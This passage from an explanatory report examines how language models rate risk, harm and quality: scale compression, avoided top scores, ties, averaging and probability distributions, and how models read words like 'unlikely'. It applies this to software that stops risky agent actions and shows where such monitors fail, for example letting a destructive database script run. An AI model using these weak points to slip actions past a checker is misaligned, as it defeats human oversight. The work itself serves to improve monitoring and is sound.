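The constant had a much larger effect on pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were ones that the human graders had passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed. The correction reduced this share to 10%, but 16% of all essays were now ones that the graders had failed and the model passed.

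### Ratings of harm

Ratings of harmfulness are closer to risk ratings than clocks or essays are, but they show a less simple pattern. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected 1,580 associations from stories written by language models, such as a link between women and administrative jobs. They asked 23 models and 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

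The models chose 5 about a third as often as people did. But their average ratings of the associations were more spread out than people's, the opposite of what compression would produce.

The two results are compatible because the models' ratings differed less from one another than the people's did. Four people who rate an association 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3 although nobody chose the middle, while four models that all rate it 4 average 4 although none used the top of the scale. Chance can't easily explain why the models' averages were more spread out. About eight people rated each association, compared with 23 models, and averages over smaller groups vary more by chance, so the people's averages should have been more spread out.

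Avoiding the top score is thus separate from compression. It can still matter for a threshold, because software that checks each action usually has one rating rather than an average of 23. If a model rarely gives the top score, few actions will reach a threshold set there, however well the model spreads its other ratings.

On average, the models rated the associations only 0.11 points less harmful than people did, but the gap varied by topic. The models gave lower harm ratings than people to stereotypes about income, age and religion, and higher ratings to stereotypes about gender. A habit in how the models use the scale would not explain these differences between topics, so at least part of the disagreement must be about the stereotypes themselves.

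Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a statistical model that keeps strictness and scale use apart. Nine language models answered ten questions about social media comments, including whether a comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for genocide. Most questions had five possible answers. For each pair of neighbouring answers, the statistical model assumes:

log(probability of the higher answer ÷ probability of the lower one) = C − Q − R − S

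Here C is how hateful the comment is, Q is how much hatefulness the question requires, R is how strict the rater is about calling anything hateful, and S is the extra hatefulness needed to move up to a given answer. R accounts for a uniform shift in a rater's answers. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has a low S for leaving the bottom answer and a high S for reaching the top one.

The language models ranked the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, and spaced the milder questions similarly. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they agreed only when the comments were considerably more severe. This is a higher threshold at the severe end of the range rather than compression toward the middle. It may not be an artifact, because a careful reader might reasonably refuse to call an insult dehumanising.

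The answers to those three questions also did not work as a scale, because a stronger answer did not consistently require more hatefulness than the one below it. The values of S were therefore out of order. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so agreement between several models does not prove that they are using the levels as intended.

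### Why ratings might shrink toward the middle

People compress their judgements too. For example, they tend to overestimate the length of short lines and underestimate that of long ones (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020). Models could have learned this pattern from human text, as they may have learned a preference for round numbers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may pick up a human dislike of extreme ratings from later training on human feedback. Like Dai and Wang, they didn't compare models before and after that training. When rating stereotypes, models also avoided the top score more than people did, so imitation alone can't explain those ratings, and something in the training would have had to exaggerate the human habit.

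Compression can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. An extreme answer needs strong evidence, so someone who is unsure or judging an ambiguous case has good reason to answer nearer the middle. Igor Douven made this argument about people's answers on rating scales, and *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, a study of how people hear speech as song, summarises it.

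In its simplest Bayesian form, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expected average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the evidence becomes less reliable. Xiang, Graeber and colleagues tested predictions of this account on people in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*. Participants estimated the number of dots in a picture shown for either a tenth of a second or two seconds. Their estimates moved closer to the average when they saw the picture briefly and when they felt less confident.

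Language models sometimes behave in a similar way. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested how nine models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. In one of the length tasks, Llama 4 Maverick's estimates shifted toward the middle of the range. The researchers note that a model could produce the same pattern by following a crude rule instead of weighing evidence. They therefore made the images blurrier, or gave the models more context, and checked whether the models relied more on the expected average. The more capable models often did. This supports hedging as an explanation for estimates of physical quantities, but the study did not test judgements of quality or harm.

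Whether to correct the ratings depends on why they are compressed. If w is 0.5 and the expected average is 50, the Bayesian formula becomes the compression rule from the start of this section, with the model's uncertain evidence in place of the true risk. If the model estimates the true risk accurately but reports it in compressed form, actions rated 70 have a true risk of 90, and stretching the scale restores the right values. If the ratings are compressed because the model correctly allows for uncertain evidence, the true risks of those actions average 70, and stretching the scale would exaggerate the danger. An operator can tell the two cases apart by having reliable people assess a sample of the actions rated near 70.

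If the ratings are used only to decide which actions to stop, lowering the threshold has the same effect as stretching the scale. In the invented example, the compressing model reports actions worth 84 and 90 as 67 and 70, so a threshold of 68 stops only the riskier one. But models tend to give round numbers, and if this model also rounds to the nearest ten, it reports both actions as 70. Without compression, it would have reported 80 and 90. No threshold can separate two actions with the same rating, and stretching the scale would turn both ratings into 90.

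## What is lost when many actions get the same score

If a model uses k levels of a risk scale, the operator has k − 1 useful thresholds, one for each gap between neighbouring levels. If the model rates every action either 20 or 85, the operator has only one, because thresholds of 30 and 80 stop the same actions. Each level that the model rarely uses adds a threshold, but moving the threshold past such a level changes what happens to very few actions.

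To treat actions with the same rating differently, the software has to choose among them at random or get more information, for example from a second model, a list of forbidden commands or a person.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a model rates each one LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The figures are invented.

| Rating | Benign actions (9,980) | Dangerous actions (20) |
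|---|---|---|
| LOW | 90% (8,982) | 10% (2) |
| MEDIUM | 9% (898) | 40% (8) |
| HIGH | 1% (100) | 50% (10) |

The operator must choose between two thresholds. Stopping only HIGH actions catches 10 of the 20 dangerous ones, with about 100 false alarms. Stopping MEDIUM actions as well catches 18, but interrupts the user with about 998 false alarms.

An operator who wants something in between could stop some of the MEDIUM actions at random. Catching 16 dangerous actions on average would require stopping three quarters of the MEDIUM actions, which would bring the false alarms to about 773.

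Now suppose the model can divide MEDIUM into two levels. The lower level receives 7% of all benign actions and 10% of all dangerous ones, and the upper level receives 2% of all benign actions and 30% of all dangerous ones.

| Lowest rating stopped | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Added false alarms per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Upper MEDIUM | 16 | 299 | 33 |
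| Lower MEDIUM | 18 | 998 | 349 |

The new threshold catches 16 dangerous actions with about 299 false alarms, fewer than half as many as there would be if actions were stopped at random until the same number of dangerous ones were caught. The two old thresholds work as before. Most of the dangerous actions in the MEDIUM group were in a small part of it, and with the three-level scale the operator could not stop that part alone.

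### Why AUROC hardly changes

Written with probabilities instead of counts of pairs, the formula from the first section is:

AUROC = P(dangerous above benign) + ½ × P(tie)

The half is what random choice would achieve, since a coin toss puts the dangerous action first half the time. With three levels, the calculation is:

P(dangerous above benign) = 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.855

P(tie) = 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.131

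AUROC = 0.855 + 0.0655 ≈ 0.921

Splitting MEDIUM in two raises the first probability to 0.876 and lowers the second to 0.108, so AUROC is 0.930. Someone comparing the two scales by AUROC alone might dismiss the difference of 0.01.

The change is small because only 3.6% of all pairs (0.40 × 0.09) have a dangerous and a benign action both rated MEDIUM. AUROC already counts each of those pairs as half, so even perfect sorting within MEDIUM would add just 0.018. But it would let the operator catch 18 dangerous actions with about 100 false alarms instead of 998. Most of the pairs in AUROC include one of the 8,982 benign actions rated LOW, which neither threshold would stop. An operator choosing between scales should therefore also compare false alarms at the detection rate they need.

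Ties can also make AUROC uncertain. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the example of a reader who rated 58 brain scans from patients without disease and 51 from patients with it, on a five-level scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Taking one scan from each group makes 2,958 possible pairs, and in 310 of them both scans had the same rating. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.893. A finer scale could have given anything from 0.841, if it put every tied pair in the wrong order, to 0.946, if it put them all in the right order.

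Hanley and McNeil argue that a coarse scale tends to make the AUROC too low. They report that a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gives 0.911. The fit assumes that the reader's suspicion varies continuously and follows a bell curve in each group of patients. If the reader had no finer impression of the tied scans, a finer scale would recover nothing, and 0.893 would better describe the reader's ability.

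### How many levels people can use

Splitting MEDIUM likewise helped only because the invented model put three quarters of the dangerous MEDIUM actions, and less than a quarter of the benign ones, in the upper part. If a model divided MEDIUM arbitrarily, the added threshold would be no better than stopping MEDIUM actions at random.

Psychologists have long studied how many levels human raters can use. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. They rated each aspect on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Most filled in the questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

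The correlation between the two occasions was 0.86 for the three-point scale, 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales, and 0.90 for the 101-point scale. Preston and Colman also tested how well each scale separated the third of respondents who were most satisfied overall from the third who were least satisfied. The t statistic, which compares the difference between two groups with the variation inside them, was 16.8 for three points, 23.7 for nine and 23.4 for 101, so the 101-point scale separated the groups no better than the nine-point scale. The lower consistency of the 101-point scale may have come from its format, because respondents had to write down a number instead of circling a printed one.

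*Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) recommends between four and seven levels, based on simulated data that showed little gain beyond seven. It also cautions that offering more levels than people can tell apart is likely to add measurement error.

More recent evidence suggests that a fine scale need not do harm. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, had 3,434 Taiwanese school students rate their career interests by moving an icon along a scale. Different classes used different scales, ranging from five points to a continuous line. Reliability, the estimated share of the variation between students that is not measurement error, rose fastest up to seven or eight points but was highest for the 101-point scale and the continuous line. For one of the six types of interest,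 it was 0.626 with five points, 0.729 with seven and 0.835 with 101.

A coarse scale may lose more information than these experiments suggest when an action gets just one rating. Preston and Colman mostly analysed totals over five questions, and five answers on a three-point scale can produce eleven different totals. Yang and colleagues combined ten answers for each type of interest. In their simulations with 200 people, a finer scale helped more on a shorter test. Replacing three levels with a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 on an 11-question test, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on a 61-question test.

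The limit of about seven levels may not apply to language models. Preston and Colman link it to the limits of human short-term memory, whereas the number of levels a model uses in practice may depend more on which numbers it has learned to favour.

### What radiologists lose on a shorter scale

Radiologists' ratings are more like risk ratings than shop reviews are, because a radiologist judges how suspicious something looks and a threshold can turn that judgement into a decision. In *Quasi-Continuous and Discrete Confidence Rating Scales for Observer Performance Studies*, ten radiologists rated the likelihood that breast masses were malignant, from 0 to 100. The researchers then merged these ratings into 21, 11 or 6 levels. When the radiologists worked without computer assistance, the AUROC was 0.787 on the original scale, 0.787 with 21 levels, 0.786 with 11 and 0.787 with 6.

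Merging finished ratings doesn't show how the radiologists would have used a scale with only six levels. But the paper also cites an experiment by Rockette and colleagues in which readers used both a 5-point and a 100-point scale. The difference in AUROC was not statistically significant.

Uneven levels caused much more trouble. The researchers also grouped the ratings to imitate the standard five-category scale for reporting mammograms, with one category covering every likelihood from 3 to 94. One radiologist's AUROC was 0.828 on the original scale and 0.953 after this grouping, but 0.689 when the wide category ended at 70 instead of 94. With the first grouping, the software could not fit a curve for two of the ten radiologists. A few levels can describe a rater's performance well if the cases are spread across them, but not if most of the uncertain cases share one level.

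Even the reassuring result for six levels should be interpreted cautiously, because these AUROCs come from smooth curves fitted to the ratings, which fill in the spaces between the real operating points. In the example with 10,000 actions, a curve of the kind that Hanley and McNeil describe, drawn through the HIGH and MEDIUM thresholds, would include a point where 16 dangerous actions are caught with about 500 false alarms. No threshold on the three-level scale produces that result. Researchers can use the curve to compare radiologists, but an operator has to choose one of the real points.

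### Averaging repeated ratings

An operator can get finer scores from the same scale by asking the model to rate each action several times and averaging the ratings. Suppose LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH count as 1, 2 and 3. If the model rates one upload MEDIUM nine times and HIGH once, the average is 2.1. If it rates another MEDIUM six times and HIGH four times, the average is 2.4. A single rating would most likely have been MEDIUM for both. The method requires some randomness in the model's output, since ten identical ratings have the same average as one.

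Stureborg and colleagues compared single GPT-4 ratings of news summaries with averages of ten ratings. They measured agreement with human experts using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging increased the number of possible scores from 5 to 41, and agreement rose from 0.339 to 0.397. On a scale from 1 to 10, averaging increased the number of possible scores from 10 to 91, but agreement fell from 0.428 to 0.389.

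The comparison changed the temperature as well as the number of ratings. The single ratings used temperature 0, while the repeated ones used temperature 1 so that they would vary. Averaging may have helped on both scales while the higher temperature hurt, with a net gain only on the coarser scale. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that the temperature may explain the drop. The averages also agreed with the experts to a similar degree on every scale, including 0.379 on a scale from 1 to 100, as expected if averaging mostly recovers the same underlying judgement whichever scale the model uses.

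The operator can save model calls by repeating only some of the ratings. In the earlier example, rating every action nine more times would take 90,000 extra calls. Repeating only the 906 MEDIUM ratings would take about 8,200, and those ties matter most for the choice of threshold, although the two dangerous actions rated LOW would still run.

### Using the probabilities behind a rating

Averaging many samples approximates something that the model computes in a single pass, namely the probability of each possible rating. The mean of this distribution is:

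mean rating = Σ rating × P(rating)

The two uploads from the first section both received a written rating of 85. Suppose the model gave 85 a probability of 60% in both cases and split the rest between 75 and 95. For the public test report, 75 had a probability of 35% and 95 had 5%, so the mean was 82. For the password file, those two probabilities were reversed, so the mean was 88. Software that stops uploads scoring 85 or higher would stop both if it used the written ratings, but only the password file if it used the means.

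Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on judgements of answer quality. They had four language models evaluate pairs of chatbot responses for which people had already chosen the better one. In one set-up, the model scored each response separately from 1 to 9. A correct choice counted as one point and a tie as half a point, as in AUROC.

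On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs, using the mean score instead of the most probable one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 72.2% to 79.3%. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across all models and set-ups.

Ties account for nearly all of the gain in those two cases. GPT-4o's most probable scores were tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean was right 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credited for a tie. That adds about 3.7 percentage points (0.17 × 22) of the total gain of 4.0. Llama's scores were tied on 35% of the pairs, where the mean was right 69% of the time, which adds about 6.7 of its 7.1 points. The models' score probabilities therefore held some information about which response was better even when the most probable scores were the same. Offering more levels didn't make the most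 probable scores reflect that information, since GPT-4o's were tied slightly more often on a scale from 1 to 99.

The probabilities do not always add this much information. They hardly improved the AUROC of Merdjanovska and colleagues' confidence ratings. An operator can check this by pairing dangerous and benign actions that received the same rating and counting how often the dangerous one has the higher mean. If that happens in only about half the pairs, the mean's extra decimals do not help tell the two kinds of action apart.

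The method works less well when the model explains its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that even a brief explanation greatly narrowed the distribution. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single responses fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The mean then improved accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 4.0. Once the model has written an argument for one score, the alternatives lose most of their probability. Repeated ratings may work better for a model that reasons first, because each one can follow a different line of reasoning, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

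They did test ways of giving more weight to the worst plausible score. One method used the lowest score to which the model gave a probability of at least about 1%. This worked better than using the most probable score on both test sets, but worse than using the mean. Another method lowered the mean according to how far the distribution extended below it, and performed about as well as the unadjusted mean. For risk ratings, a higher score is more cautious, so the equivalent would be to raise an action's score when the model gives some probability to HIGH. That could catch a dangerous action whose most probable rating is MEDIUM, but it would also raise the score of any harmless action whose rating is uncertain.

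## What "low risk" and "unlikely" mean as numbers

If a model writes "unlikely" for a 30% chance of data loss and the operator takes the word to mean about 5%, the software will run actions that the operator would have wanted to check. People have long misread one another's probability words in the same way, and researchers test models against studies of how people use them.

### What people mean by probability words

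In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant a chance of about 65%, while a senior reader at the State Department thought it meant a much lower one. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board responsible for the estimate what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

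Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. The table had no phrase for a chance of 15%. It never became standard, partly because some colleagues objected that it gave language a false precision.

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, which is roughly how OpenHands uses UNKNOWN. But he noted that people also use the word for a low chance, below 20%, 30% or 40%. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) brings together 20 studies of 52 expressions. The average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between groups such as students, physicians and science writers, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different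 people.

Similar group averages can hide large differences between individuals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability the authors meant. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

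Some volunteers could open the official definitions at any time, but this helped only a little. Each person also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for each term. Both values fell within the official range 6% of the time for people without the definitions and 14% of the time for people with them.

Printing numbers beside the words in every sentence worked better. It reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and lowered the median estimate for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, which was still above the official limit. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words again improved agreement.

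The order of the word and the number can also affect how people interpret them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people more often associated the phrase with outcomes at the very end of the range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct value.

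Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% on NATO's scale and 66–100% on the IPCC's. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, according to Wintle, Fraser and colleagues' *Verbal probabilities* (2019), while the IPCC uses it for probabilities up to 10%. A model's training data probably includes text that follows several of these conventions and far more text that follows none.

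### How models translate the same words

Early tests of language models found only partial agreement with people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even".

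*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them newer, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt gave one of 11 expressions and asked for the probability of the event it described, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It also explained what 0, 50 and 100 stood for, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. Each model answered ten times per expression, at its provider's default temperature. Petridis and colleagues compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages.

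On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. They gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but their numbers for most other words were higher than people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and about 37 for people.

People's answers for "possible" tend to fall near either 0 or 50, so the human average is a poor guide to what any one person means. The models' average is close to one of these two common meanings. The ambiguity still matters for risk scales. For example, the rubric in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* uses "possible", the least stable word that Petridis and colleagues tested, for its middle level.

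They also checked whether opposites add up. If "likely" means 70%, one might expect "unlikely" to mean 30%. The antonym gap measures the departure from this:

antonym gap = mean for a word + mean for its opposite − 100

| Pair | Models' gap | People's gap |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

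A negative gap means that the two numbers add up to less than 100. For people, this happens because negative words are more extreme than positive ones. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* found that positive expressions such as "likely" were generally closer to 50% than negative ones such as "unlikely".

A rule of thumb from Mosteller and Youtz gives almost the same gaps. They found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearest end of the scale. If "likely" is at 70, it is 30 points from certainty, so "unlikely" should be 15 points from impossibility. The two add up to 85, which is 15 short of 100, so the gap is −15. Adding "very" halves both distances, which puts "very likely" at 85 and "very unlikely" at 7.5, with a gap of −7.5.

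The difference between the models' gap and people's gap is how much higher the models rated the two words in total. It is about 11 points for "likely" and "unlikely", 7 for "probable" and "improbable", and 3 for the two phrases with "very". The four words without "very" therefore average about 4.5 points each. The models' excess was about 2 points larger for the negative words than for the positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive because the statistical evidence is weak.

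Human answers can shift by more than this when the wording changes. In Budescu and colleagues' climate experiment, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" without printed numbers were 67% and 33%, which leaves no gap. Those are medians rather than means, and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, which may have confused readers. Still, an operator who reads "unlikely" in a sentence about a command may not think of the number in the benchmark. This comparison doesn't justify correcting every model's "unlikely" downward by five points.

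Petridis and colleagues repeated the test, this time asking for a short explanation with the number. Most models' answers became more consistent, but the models differed more from one another and still gave higher numbers than people did. Some explanations introduced new errors. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the literal text of the prompt would occur. Software that stored only the number would have recorded a negligible risk.

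Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible" when they had to explain their answers. They may have used different senses of the word in different trials.

### From a number to a word and back

A model can agree with people on average and still use words inconsistently. To test for this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word or phrase and asked for a number. The difference between the two numbers is the round-trip error. If a model turns 35 into "unlikely" and then "unlikely" into 20, the error is 15.

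Something similar can happen when one model writes a warning in words and a second model turns it into a score. Suppose the first model's estimate was 35, but the second model recovers a score of 20 from the warning. If the threshold for approval is 30, the software would run an action that should have waited for approval.

Some round-trip error is unavoidable when a model uses few distinct values. Suppose it uses only five, spaced evenly at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each has to stand for a stretch of the scale 20 points wide, so a number can be up to 10 points from the nearest value and is 5 points away on average. With k evenly spaced values, each stretch is 100/k points wide, and the average error is a quarter of that:

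smallest average error = 25 ÷ k

With one value, the formula gives 25, the average error of a model that ignores the input and always answers 50.

Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers for each model and ran the round trip five times with each number, for a total of 150 trials per model. The table lists how many distinct values each model returned, the smallest average error possible with that many values, and the model's actual average error.

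| Model | Distinct values | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.32 | 5.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.79 | 6.74 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.92 | 7.15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 |
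| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.09 | 8.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

The bottom four models did worse than a model that always answered 50. Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Within each family, smaller models generally had larger errors. This matters because a developer who wants a cheap check on every action may well pick a small model.

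A model's error above the minimum can come from badly placed values as well as inconsistency. The paper's main text attributes all of this excess error to inconsistency, but the appendix acknowledges the effect of placement. A model that always chose the nearest of 5, 15, 50, 85 and 95 would be perfectly consistent, but its average error would be about 6.9, compared with 5 for five evenly spaced values.

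The count of distinct values can also overstate how fine a model's scale is, because it includes every number the model returned in the 150 trials, even if the model gave the same word a different number each time. GPT-OSS-20B returned the most distinct values, but its choice of words was the third least stable of the 19. Some of its error above the minimum may come from having fewer usable levels than the count suggests.

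An average error of 4.5 points also matters more at the low end of the scale. It makes little difference to a 50% chance, but if a 1% chance of disaster becomes 5.5%, the expected loss is more than five times as high. The test used only 30 numbers drawn from the whole range, so it provides little evidence about such small probabilities, where many of the worst accidents would lie.

### When the model doubts the statement

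Petridis and colleagues tested the words alone. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, put them in sentences about what someone believes, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". They asked people and ten models how probable the speaker thought the event was, setting aside their own opinions. They first used statements that nobody could check, such as a claim about how many pets someone's boss has. On these, seven of the models matched the human group's answers better than individual people did on average.

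They then used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. The question was only how sure the speaker sounded, so whether Lima really is the capital of Peru should not affect the answer. Yet the six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers that were on average 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the models' difference between true and false statements reached 49.5 points.

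If 49.5 is an average over the six models, "possible" alone accounts for about half of the overall difference (49.5 ÷ 14 expressions ≈ 3.5). The other words would then be much less sensitive to the model's beliefs. The effect also appeared with 400 additional statements taken from school science questions, where nine of the ten models showed significant differences of about 6 to 17 points.

The same problem might arise when an agent reads in a tool's manual that a command could "possibly" erase data. A model trained on text that describes the command as safe may interpret "possibly" as a much lower probability than a model trained on no text about the command. Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, so the model's own information was irrelevant, but a risk rating should draw on all the information the model has. The lower probability may therefore be reasonable, but it is a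 mistake if the manual is right and the model's information is out of date.

### Why "low risk" is harder to translate

"Unlikely" refers to a probability, but "low risk" can mean that harm is improbable, that it would be mild, or that the user would find it acceptable. Petridis et al. and Belem et al. tested only probability words, so their results can't show in which of these senses a model uses "low risk", or how consistently.

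Suppose an agent proposes two scripts. One updates the live database that a business depends on and has a 1% chance of deleting it. The other tidies a report and has a 60% chance of causing a formatting error. Losing the database would cost $200,000, and fixing the report would cost $2.

| Meaning of "risk" | Database script | Report script |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | LOW (1%) | HIGH (60%) |
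| Severity of harm | HIGH | LOW |
| Expected loss | HIGH ($2,000) | LOW ($1.20) |
| Acceptability to the user | LOW if there is a tested backup | HIGH if the report is due in court today |

A model that rates likelihood would make the software stop the report script and run the database script, even if it estimated both probabilities perfectly. The last row depends on facts that may not be in the command, such as whether a backup exists, so two careful raters could disagree about it even if they agreed about everything else.

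Switching between meanings also stops the ratings from separating dangerous actions from benign ones. Suppose dangerous actions resemble the database script and benign ones resemble the report script. If the model always rates severity, every dangerous action gets HIGH and every benign one gets LOW, so the AUROC is 1. If it always rates likelihood, the order is reversed and the AUROC is 0. If it picks a meaning at random for each action, both types get HIGH half the time. The AUROC is then 0.5, the same as for random ratings, even though the model has judged the likelihood and severity of every action correctly.

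Budescu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the severity of an event changed how people interpreted words that seem to describe only its probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies of what such terms mean as numbers, therefore separates mild and severe outcomes. Across the studies, "rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but individual interpretations varied widely.

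Some scales combine severity and likelihood on purpose. Anthropic's support page on Claude Security defines severity levels for flaws in software, not for an agent's actions. A Critical flaw allows serious damage and is open to anyone on the network, while a Low one has limited impact and is hard to exploit. Each label has a definite meaning, but someone who sees only the label can't tell how much of the rating comes from the damage and how much from the difficulty of the attack.

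### Labels made from numerical scores

Software can get a numeric score from a model and assign the label itself, so that the label doesn't depend on how the model uses the phrase "low risk". OpenHands does this with GraySwan's scores. According to OpenHands' *Set Conversation Security Analyzer*, scores up to 0.3 are labelled LOW by default, scores above 0.3 and up to 0.7 MEDIUM, and scores above 0.7 HIGH.

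LOW now means a score of at most 0.3, but how dangerous a LOW action can be depends on what the score measures. OpenHands calls it a violation score, and an action can violate a policy without doing much harm. If the score were the probability of a violation, LOW would include actions with a 30% chance of violating a policy, which is three times the average estimate for "rare" in the health studies.

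If the score measured only the likelihood of harm, the database script would score 0.01 and get LOW, and the report script would score 0.60 and get MEDIUM. Both would run, because OpenHands' confirmation policy by default stops only actions rated HIGH or UNKNOWN. Lowering the upper cut-off to 0.5 would stop the report script but not the database script. No pair of cut-offs could stop the database script and let the report script run, because the report script has the higher score.

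The cut-offs also give scores as far apart as 0.31 and 0.70 the same label, MEDIUM, while 0.70 and 0.71 get different labels and, by default, different outcomes.

OpenHands shows the label to the user in the request for approval, so a person has to interpret it too. Cut-offs that follow ordinary usage can make this easier. Budescu describes an analysis that derived new boundaries for the IPCC's terms from how Americans used them, then tested the boundaries on Australian and British readers. About 40% of these readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones, so most were still outside.

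A user who sees HIGH may also not know where the label came from. When several analyzers are in use, it may come from a score above 0.7, a match with a forbidden command or the agent's own choice of word. The software treats all three the same way, although only the first corresponds to a number.

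## What happens when the range or the number of points is changed

Software that uses numerical ratings can use ranges other than 0 to 100. Switching from whole numbers between 0 and 100 to those between 0 and 10 changes both the range and the number of levels, so comparing these two scales can't show which change mattered. In the experiments below, models rated their confidence in answers, the quality or toxicity of texts, and the probabilities in word problems, but not agent actions.

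### Thirteen scales for the same questions

Dai and Wang tried twelve other scales on the same three test sets, in addition to the 0-to-100 scale where they found so much clustering. They always told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence at all and the highest meant absolute certainty. They converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1, so 15 on a 0-to-20 scale became 0.75.

They compared the scales with a measure called meta-d′ (read "meta dee-prime"). Its calculation starts with a cut-off, such as 0.9, that divides the ratings into high and low. H is the share of right answers with a high rating, and F is the share of wrong answers with a high rating. H and F correspond to a threshold's detection rate and false-alarm rate.

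meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

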